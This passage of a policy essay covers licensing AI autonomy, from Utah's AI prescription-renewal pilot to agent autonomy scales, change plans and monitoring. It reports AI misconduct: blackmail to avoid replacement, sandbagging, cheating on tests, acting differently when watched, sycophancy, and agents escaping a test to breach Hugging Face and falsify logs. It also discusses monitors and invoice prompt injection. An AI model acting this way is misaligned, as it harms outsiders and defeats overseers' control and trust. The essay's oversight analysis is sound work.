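A commenter in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's software cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. A doctor with the patient's full medical record could at least look up the last reading. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but not test results or a doctor's notes.

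In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to a patient's full record before a renewal. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends a compromise in which Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and must record their reasons if they decline. The office argued that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. It also argued that many ordinary renewals are made without the full record. For example, a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review, and a Utah pharmacist can already provide an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission.

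Comparing Doctronic with ordinary practice is fair, because patients would not otherwise get an ideal doctor. The emergency refill is a weaker precedent, because it is meant to cover a temporary gap and the pharmacist usually knows something about the customer. The office conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats.

The office's other main argument was that the drug list already excluded medicines requiring routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory values before the software releases apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone. If these drugs need tests, the list did not exclude all such medicines, and the case for requiring records is stronger than the office acknowledged. The proposed safeguards are still sensible, and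 include questions about bleeding before each refill of the clot-preventing drugs and a doctor's visit after about 90 days.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company said it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet decided whether the company would carry the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

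### "Doctor, not device"

In the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the sandbox law, said that the pilot reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". He meant that automation should support human judgement, which describes Phase 1 well but Phase 3 badly. The same announcement called Doctronic the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills".

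The phrase also suggests a legal theory, though Cullimore did not propose one. If software does a doctor's job, perhaps the state should license it as it licenses doctors, instead of leaving FDA to regulate it as a device. The state's slides for the medical board list this among several long-term possibilities. Under this option, FDA would evaluate the AI's training, and the state would then monitor it through a "digital residency".

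FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene for now, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but this does not amount to authorisation. Utah can suspend only its own rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force, so the pilot can continue only as long as FDA chooses not to intervene. FDA would have more reason to step in if the software reached Phase 3, because no clinician would check most renewals.

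### Still under full review

Seven months after the announcement, Doctronic was still in Phase 1, so the software had not yet renewed a prescription without a doctor's approval. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026. The office can extend a pilot but does not do so automatically, and its published answers that month still described an extension as undecided.

In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also signed on. Nolla's software may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, under stricter terms than Doctronic's. Two doctors must approve every prescription at first, and the company can apply for lighter review only after at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases. A severe adverse event triggers a return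 to full human review. A threshold like this also needs a definition of agreement, because Doctronic's early results would fail a 95% test if only the first doctor's opinion counted but pass if either doctor's did.

### Why this task could be staged

The office says it chose refills first because "the task is narrow" and the safety question is easy to state. A clinician has already chosen the drug, the patient already takes it, and the software can only renew the prescription or refer the patient. Reviewers can therefore calculate how often they agree with the software's decisions. Decisions in an operation would be much harder to count, because a robot makes thousands of small movements and a surgeon may disagree with the angle of one cut but accept the result.

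Doctors also make the same decision every day, so the state can compare the AI with them. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to report how often the AI disagrees with doctors alongside a measured rate of disagreement between doctors. This baseline is easy to obtain for renewals because two doctors can read the same file. Surgery doesn't allow the same comparison, because an operation such as gallbladder removal can't be repeated on the same patient.

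Finally, the software can hand a request over to a doctor with little harm to the patient. A patient who asks before the tablets run out can usually wait for a video call, so the state could accept software that referred 28% of requests. If a surgical robot stopped in 28% of operations, a surgeon would have to take over partway through surgery each time.

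## Grading the autonomy of general AI agents

Utah could grade Doctronic's software by its record because the software had one narrow task. A general AI agent may read a contract, write a program and pay a bill in the same afternoon. A regulator would need a scale that remains valid across different tasks before it could license such an agent in stages.

Feng and colleagues propose a five-level autonomy scale for AI agents. It describes the role left to the user, whereas surgical scales mostly describe what the machine does.

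### One invoice at five levels

Suppose a company receives an invoice for $4,800 from a supplier of office chairs. Its agent can read email, search the purchase records, use the accounting software and make payments. The agent has these same tools at every level of autonomy.

| Level | User's role | How the invoice gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user checks the invoice and pays it. On request, the agent finds the original order or fills in a form. |
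| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work. The agent matches the invoice to the order while the user asks whether the chairs arrived. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for advice on the way, such as which budget to charge. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a bank password or a signature for a payment this large. |
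| 5 | Observer | The agent pays. The user can read the log or switch the agent off. |

A Level 3 agent asks an open question, such as "Which budget should this come from?", while a Level 4 agent has already chosen an answer and asks for a yes or no. At Level 4, the approver sees only the agent's preferred answer and has much less reason to think about the others.

A Level 4 agent also has to recognise when to ask. New bank details in the supplier's latest email may be a routine update or an attempted fraud, and an agent that treats them as routine will change the details without consulting anyone. Feng and colleagues list recognising when to ask as an unsolved problem, along with the possibility that an agent with bad aims could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

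They doubt that Level 5 is worth the risk in most cases. It may be justified in a closed test environment, or where human involvement demonstrably makes the results worse. The off-switch gives little protection when an agent pays an invoice, because the user may not read the log until the money has gone.

The "user" in this scheme need not be a person. If an AI purchasing agent passes an invoice to a payment agent and approves the payment, the payment agent is working at Level 4 even though no human has seen the invoice. A regulator who wanted human approval would have to ask for it explicitly.

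### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The issuer might be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a company, or a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

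To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. The certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or surroundings changed, although renewal could be quick after a minor change. If the chair company's agent had a certificate for reading invoices and then gained access to the bank account, its developer would have to apply again.

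Feng and colleagues propose testing agents with an "assisted evaluation". The issuer sets a pass mark, say 95% of test invoices handled correctly, and first runs the agent with no help. An agent that passes is at Level 5. If it fails, a user starts giving approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches the pass mark. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level.

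This test has a weakness as a basis for permission because it doesn't distinguish agents designed to ask for help from agents that need help because they are bad at the job. A payment agent that consults nobody and gets a third of the invoices wrong would fail the first round and could receive a low autonomy level, even though it needs a limit. The issuer should care more about whether the agent can pay without the user than about how well it does so.

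### Keeping ability and permission apart

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion by using two scales. Zheng's team at ExxonMobil wrote the scheme for reviewing the company's own AI projects. One scale grades what an agent can do, from C1 to C5. The other grades what the company allows it to do, from A1 to A5, and each level has a nickname for the human's part: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off.

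Reviewers first grade the agent's capability, which determines the highest permission it can receive. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable based on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it and who would be responsible for it. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission. An agent that is too risky even at A1 needs a new design. Zheng and colleagues applied the method to a data-engineering agent already in use at the company and gave it less permission than its capability allowed.

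The important boundary is between A3 and A4. At A3, a person must approve each action or be able to reverse it, or the company must have a way to limit the damage. At A4, the agent may take irreversible actions without asking, within limits people set beforehand. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves changes to a program, which a programmer can undo, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. They expect most real agents to stay at A1 to A3.

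Under this method, an agent that could easily handle the chair invoice from start to finish might still have to wait for a signature. The scheme is limited by its lack of independent approval, since the company that benefits from the savings also decides whether the risk is acceptable. Letting the company decide may be enough for a refinery with its own safety engineers.

### A permission that drops by itself

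The most detailed of these schemes is for robots. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, would require three things before a robot could work near people: a safety test of its AI model, an independent assessment of the whole machine, and permission to do the job. The permission, called a grant, covers one robot, one class of task and one site. A robot allowed to deliver meals by itself in one care home would need another grant to do so in the home next door.

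Grants run from A0 (remote control) to A5 (open autonomy), and there is deliberately no way to earn A5. Other features of the job can lower the maximum grant. A robot that keeps learning on site is limited to A3, and one that physically assists people is limited to A2, with live supervision. Clinical actions are limited to A1, with the robot as an instrument under continuous supervision. Read literally, the A1 limit would forbid the bone mills surgeons already use, since a mill does the cutting itself.

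A new grant is provisional. In the example Eide and Holt give, a meal-delivery robot starts at A2 and can move up to A3 after at least 400 supervised hours with these results:

- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour;
- the correct emergency routine in at least 98% of the cases that call for it;
- no unresolved injury or near miss.

If the robot later fails the conditions for keeping its grant, the grant is suspended and automatically drops one level. An injury that needs treatment revokes it. Regulators of surgical robots have no similar mechanism, which is useful because nobody has to persuade the manufacturer before reducing the robot's autonomy.

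The numbers are weaker than they look. A limit of 0.25 per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that really needed four times as many would average four in that time, and if interventions occur independently, its chance of having one or none is:

(1 + 4) × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.09

So about one in eleven such robots would pass. Operators would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention to show with 95% confidence that a robot was within the limit. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their proposed thresholds have not been empirically validated. An automatic drop also depends on somebody noticing the problems, and a supervisor who has stopped watching will record very few interventions.

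### What AI companies grade instead

The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies also contain thresholds, but these depend mainly on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Reaching a threshold triggers safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model or filters that block dangerous requests.

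OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The definition of Critical cybersecurity capability therefore includes autonomy as an ability of the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the framework lists long-range autonomy in general only as a subject for research. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was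 already rewriting the framework in August.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) comes a little closer to grading permission. Its thresholds are for "capability or usage", and one covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could be above or below that threshold depending on what a company lets it access.

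Anthropic considers another of its thresholds met if AI research by AI roughly doubles the pace of progress, which has little to do with any single agent. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met on 10 November, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both statements can be true, but they show how hard it would be to attach a licence to this kind of threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy had a different threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

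Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety measures could keep up. The decision covered which models to offer, not what a customer could let an existing agent do. A company could run the invoice agent at Level 5 on a model that had reached none of these thresholds, or at Level 1 on one that had reached several.

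### How much freedom users give

The best public measurements of autonomy in use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the agent worked in each turn before stopping or being interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably do not explain all of it.

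Experience changed how people supervised the agent.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action through automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

These figures are compatible if experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong, which is not necessarily worse supervision. But the agent asked about every action by default at the time, so part of the change may only reflect users finding the setting they preferred. The experienced group also excludes people who gave up early, so its members may have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

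Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". The Decoder points out that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI make similar arguments. All three companies benefit if customers delegate more. Anthropic compared the autonomy users gave with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. As Anthropic notes, METR's figure measures how long the tasks would take a human, not how long the agent runs. A 50% success rate is also too low for work such as paying suppliers.

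### When approval becomes routine

Later figures are more worrying for any scheme that relies on an approver. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told the agent to stop asking about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

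Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous request. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

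An automated AI-based check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 (89.6%), so human review would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the product and wants fewer interruptions. The testers also were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The article gives no false-alarm rate for the check, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch 100%. Still, the difference is so large that a more careful group of testers would probably not reverse it.

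The result also supports a criticism that Feng and colleagues make of company thresholds. If users nearly always click to approve, an agent that needs approval to do something harmful is about as dangerous as one that does it alone. A safety test may still treat the second agent as much more dangerous.

### Why a level fits an agent less well than a robot

Two hospitals with the same version of the TSolution One divide work between surgeon and robot in much the same way, so one grade describes both reasonably well, but a general AI agent's level of autonomy can differ between two people in the same office.

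In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to grade agents by reading their code. They scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for making agents, on what each agent could do and how closely people could oversee it. Some applications could not be given a single grade because they were platforms on which users could build agents with different degrees of autonomy. AutoGen has a setting for whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never. Even an agent set to "always" may act without human input, because a developer can let it continue if nobody answers in time.

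Three researchers scored the code separately. Their agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on which actions an agent could take, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. One reason for the lower agreement on actions is that developers can add their own tools, so an agent's abilities depend partly on things outside the code being graded.

Settings can also change for many users at once. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Agents that used to stop for users' approval now mostly continued without it. On Feng's scale this is a rise in autonomy, and it didn't require a regulator's approval. The change may also have made the agents safer, if the test results hold up in ordinary use.

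A certificate could lapse when an agent's tools or settings changed, but changes in users' habits are harder to deal with. An issuer who tested the invoice agent with an attentive member of staff would correctly rate it Level 4. Six months later, the accounts clerk may approve every payment without reading it, which effectively puts the agent at Level 5 with the same tools, settings and certificate. Users may not even know what they are supposed to do under the certificate. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study in which people were unsure of their role when using an agent, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

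Surgeons form habits too, but there is normally one plan for each operation, and the surgeon has a patient on the table. Claude Code can ask its user to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and people spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to another Anthropic study. Habit is a problem in both settings but seems much worse for agents.

### Grading each action

One reply is to stop grading the agent and grade its actions, by how much harm each could do and whether anyone could undo it. A company might set these rules for paying suppliers:

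| Action | Can the company undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Nothing to undo | Agent acts alone |
| Prepare a payment without sending it | Yes | Agent acts alone |
| Pay a known supplier up to $500 | Perhaps not, but the loss is small | Agent acts alone |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | A person telephones the supplier first |
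| Pay $4,800 | Perhaps not | A person approves |

Surgical researchers already do something similar. The five checks on the robot that removed rabbits' appendixes applied to its most dangerous action, switching on the cutting current.

Claude Code's automated check also works this way, reviewing each action and trying to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval, a small version of ARC's automatic drop. The check should never allow some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site.

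This approach deals well with changing tools. If the invoice agent becomes able to order chairs as well as pay for them, the company adds a row to the table and the other rows still apply. The approach also requires a person to answer far fewer questions.

Asking fewer questions may not be enough. Even early in a session, before many requests had worn them down, Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands. The type of question may matter more. Users who approved 97% of individual requests rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. They may have rejected some plans because they preferred a different method, not because they noticed a danger, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people think harder about decisions they can understand. The clerk is more likely to stop a fraud if the screen shows "This supplier's bank details changed yesterday" than if it shows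 only "Approve payment?"

Reversibility is also hard to judge from the action alone. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. Anthropic had to give its check information about where code was going and whether the user had unsaved work. In a test, the improved check still missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is odd advice given how poorly its testers did, unless people are much more careful with their own systems.

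The most serious difficulty is that harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. An agent could pay $4,800 to a fraudster in ten instalments of $480, each under the $500 limit. To prevent this, the company needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. It could also reduce the potential damage without relying on anyone's attention, for example by giving the agent a separate bank account with only $5,000 in it. Programmers do the equivalent when they run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot spread. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new ability.

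Grading by action therefore seems a better starting point than giving an agent a single level, at least for work as familiar as paying invoices. Accountants have had a long time to learn which combinations of small steps amount to fraud, but nobody has a comparable list of harmful combinations for an agent that can do most things a person can do with a computer.

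## Controlling updates and monitoring agents after release

Without a list of harmful combinations, a developer that changes a general agent cannot know everything it should check. Medical device makers can use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) because they can name the change, the test and the pass mark in advance. AI developers change their products much more often, so they would benefit more from such a plan if they could write one.

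American law does not require AI developers to get approval before releasing a new or updated model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied to developers of the most powerful models since January 2026, instead requires them to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required, which OpenAI disputed. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group made a similar complaint in September about missing risk assessments. Both complaints came after the models were in use, and both concern commitments that OpenAI wrote itself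 and can change.

### A change plan for a general agent

A hypothetical agent can browse the web, open files and run programs on its user's computer. Over the next year, its developer expects to replace the underlying model twice, add several tools and rewrite the agent's standing instructions. The table follows FDA's template for a change plan, with invented entries. It starts with the intended use because the rest of the plan depends on it.

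| Part of the plan | What the developer could write | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | To carry out tasks on a computer at the user's request | It excludes almost nothing |
| Description of modifications | Two new models, more tools, revised instructions | Nobody can list what a new model will be able to do |
| Data management | Keep test tasks out of the training data | The model learns from much of the public internet, where test tasks often end up |
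| Retraining | Retrain when enough new data is available | It misses changes to tools and instructions |
| Performance evaluation | Pass 95% of 1,000 test tasks | Users will ask for things unlike any of the 1,000 |
| Update procedures | Number each version, notify users, keep the old version ready | It mostly works |
| Impact assessment | Weigh the risks of each change, alone and together | The risks depend on what each user connects to the agent |

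The lack of a defined intended use is the most serious problem. When the patient monitor in FDA's example unexpectedly learned to predict emergencies, its maker could not advertise this without a new submission. An agent that unexpectedly learned to find security flaws in other people's software would still be doing tasks on a computer, so its developer could argue that nothing had changed.

New models do bring abilities of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that after Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the company paused some internal work with the model until stronger security controls were in place. OpenAI noticed because it tests every major model for that ability. A change plan could require similar tests and forbid release under the plan if a new model crosses any listed threshold. This would be a real improvement, but it only works for abilities that somebody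 thought to list, which would probably not include an unexpected ability to forge receipts.

The developer could instead define the intended use by what it excludes. AI companies already do something like this when their usage policies forbid customers to use a model for weapons or fraud. But those policies bind the customer and do not limit what the agent can do. Someone also has to think of a use before banning it, which is again a problem.

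A plan built around retraining also misses many of the changes that matter. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, argues that connecting an agent to another specialist model or hospital archive often prepares it for real work better than spending the same effort on another round of training. Changes around the model can do harm just as easily. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts on the social network X. The company blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the code that supplied the model with its instructions and context, and said that the underlying model had not changed.

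It seems right to treat the model, instructions, tools and permissions as a single version, so that a change to any of them counts as a modification. A careful developer could do this for its own changes but not for those of its users, who also add tools. With 20 tools, there are 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations (2²⁰). Nearly all will be harmless, but a tool for reading email and a tool for sending money may each be safe alone and dangerous together, because a stranger's email can then influence where the money goes.

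### A change plan for an agent that pays invoices

The plan looks much better if the developer sells only the invoice agent. Its intended use might be to pay invoices of up to $5,000 each for goods the customer has ordered from suppliers they already use. The $5,000 limit is also invented.

| Part of the plan | Draft | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | As above | Yes, because anyone can recognise a payment that falls outside it |
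| Planned changes | Read more invoice formats; match orders more accurately; move to a newer model | Yes for formats and matching; for a new model, only if its tools and limits stay the same |
| Test data | 3,000 invoices from customers whose data the developer has never used, plus attempted frauds | Yes for ordinary invoices; the frauds go out of date |
| Pass marks | No wrong payment in 3,000; frauds caught at least as often as by the original version, within a fixed margin | Yes |
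| Update procedures | Notify customers; keep the previous version ready | Yes, if the developer can keep the old model |
| Outside the plan | A higher limit; a new tool; changing bank details without a telephone call; removing a human approval | These need a new application |

If an agent makes 3,000 correct payments in a row, the rule of three puts its error rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A developer can run that test overnight, whereas a surgical team would need 3,000 patients. The pass mark may still be too lenient, because a company that pays 500 invoices a month could lose a payment every other month at a 0.1% error rate. A large customer might reasonably ask for 30,000 test invoices.

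The case for a planned change is weakest when the change replaces the model. Retrained software in a bone mill can only trace bone, but a new general-purpose model in the invoice agent can also write programs and persuasive emails, and tests on invoices would not reveal how it uses those abilities. The developer should therefore put some limits outside the model. The payment software can refuse any amount above $5,000 and any account not on the customer's list, whichever model makes the request. These limits are stronger than any FDA has for intended use, since a surgeon can legally use a cleared robot for an operation not on its label.

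Fraud is harder to plan for because criminals change their methods when an agent starts catching them, whereas the shape of a knee doesn't change in response to a better robot. Some criminals will hide instructions in an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account. A test built from last year's frauds would therefore become steadily easier. The plan could require the developer to hire people to attack each new version before release and could limit how many attacks may succeed, though the result would depend heavily on the attackers' skill.

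Many agent companies also rent their model from a larger developer, which may change or retire it on its own schedule. The invoice company would then have to change its product whether or not the new version had passed testing. Its plan should depend on a contract that fixes the model version and gives enough notice to test a replacement.

### Can the tests carry the weight?

Under a change plan, nobody outside the company sees the test results before an update goes out. The tests therefore have to be good enough to replace an outside review, but tests of agents have some faults that tests of medical devices mostly lack.

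Fixed tests become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known programming test in which agents repair faults in public software. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models only the description of a fault and asked which file contained it. Without seeing the program, the models named the right file up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for software outside the test. The models probably owed some of their success on the test to memory. A change plan with a fixed public test would reward memorization, and even a private test loses value as developers learn from repeated attempts.

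Models can also often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This would be harmless if models behaved the same way in both settings. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. The scenario was contrived, and the gap, though large, may partly reflect other differences between the runs because the researchers did not control what the model believed. In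 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

A model might also do badly on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reported in January that AISI had found that models could do this when told to but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously. There is better evidence of cheating, which can let an agent pass a test of a skill it does not have. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary on AI law, cites METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". AISI has also counted attempts to cheat in its tests, and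 it treats its totals as lower bounds because the detection software may miss some.

Developers try to prevent such behaviour by training models to follow rules, but the effects do not reliably carry over to new situations. The models in the blackmail study had all had safety training, mostly suited to conversation, yet models from every developer in the study misbehaved in at least some cases when acting as agents. Better training can help. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike the training. They also showed that a model acts covertly less often when it realises it is being tested, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

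The developer of the invoice agent can avoid much of this by sending each real invoice to both the old version and the new one, and letting only the old one pay. Staff then compare the payments the old version made with those the new one would have made. The new version has little chance of recognising the test because the invoices are real, and an accountant can check whether each payment is correct. This method works badly for a general agent because its next step often depends on how a website or a colleague responded to the last one, and a version that is not allowed to act soon has no realistic responses to work from.

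Even a trial with real users can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company's tests and a trial with a small group of users had good results, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. After the release, the model flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no specific test for this behaviour and had given too little weight to the testers' doubts.

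Acceptance tests can probably support a change plan for the invoice agent, at least for accuracy. They cannot support one for a general agent, because its developer would have to infer from test results that the agent will behave well in untested situations, and the model may recognise the tests and behave differently during them.

### What developers can record

If tests before release are weak, surveillance after release has to catch more problems. Agents are much easier to monitor than surgical robots. FDA's database of reports doesn't include the number of operations performed, but the developer of a hosted agent can count every task. The developer can also record each command, each file the agent opened, the model version and when a user approved something. An agent's log can include most of what a bone mill's log should, at almost no extra cost.

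AI agents can also do far more tasks than surgical robots do operations. Analysts might need data from 9,000 operations to notice that a robot's update had doubled the rate of a rare injury, but an agent that does a million tasks a day completes 9,000 in 13 minutes.

That helps only if the developer can tell which tasks went wrong. A log may record that the agent paid $480 into an account, but not that the account belonged to a fraudster. The customer might find out a month later, when the real supplier asks for its money. If the agent makes 20,000 payments a day for all its customers and a faulty update misdirects one in 1,000, about 600 payments will have gone to the wrong accounts by the time the first supplier complains. Developers could find such errors sooner by asking customers to report disputed payments and linking each report to the version of the agent that made the payment.

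Privacy also limits which logs the developer can keep. An agent's log can include contracts, medical letters and passwords, and some business customers insist that the developer keep none of it. Those customers would then have to store the log themselves and hand it over after an accident.

Developers also use monitors that can stop an action before it does harm. A monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, such as the automated check in Claude Code. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of these techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

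A monitor that works on one model may not work on the next, so a change plan should also test the monitor, with its own pass mark. If a new model does its job better but the monitor catches fewer planted errors, the update should fail.

### When the harm falls on an outsider

When a surgical robot injures a patient, the patient is in the operating room and the hospital knows which machine it used, but AI agents can harm people who have never used one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

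KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming a developer, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. A hospital can read the maker's name on a surgical robot, but an agent's victim may have no way to identify its developer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that would help in ordinary business, such as when two companies' agents negotiate a price. They would help less with a break-in, because an agent evading its limits has no reason to identify itself.

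OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. They spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand transcripts, far more evidence than FDA usually has about a surgical injury. The transcripts were so long that the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record, though only on a small scale.

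An AI agent may try to alter its own log, a risk that surgical robots don't pose even when their logs are incomplete. The developer therefore has to keep the log where the agent cannot reach it, and should test that protection as carefully as it tests the agent.

The investigation was also voluntary, and OpenAI set its scope. According to the news site Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded to the problem. METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators next time. The researchers stand by their conclusions but say this concern affected some judgements during drafting and editing. By contrast, FDA's inspectors did not need Intuitive's invitation when they found the correction it had failed to report.

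METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A surgical device maker does similar work when it examines a returned instrument, but a broken cable is much easier to recognise than a training run that caused a model to cheat.

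### What the law makes developers report

*SB 53* requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
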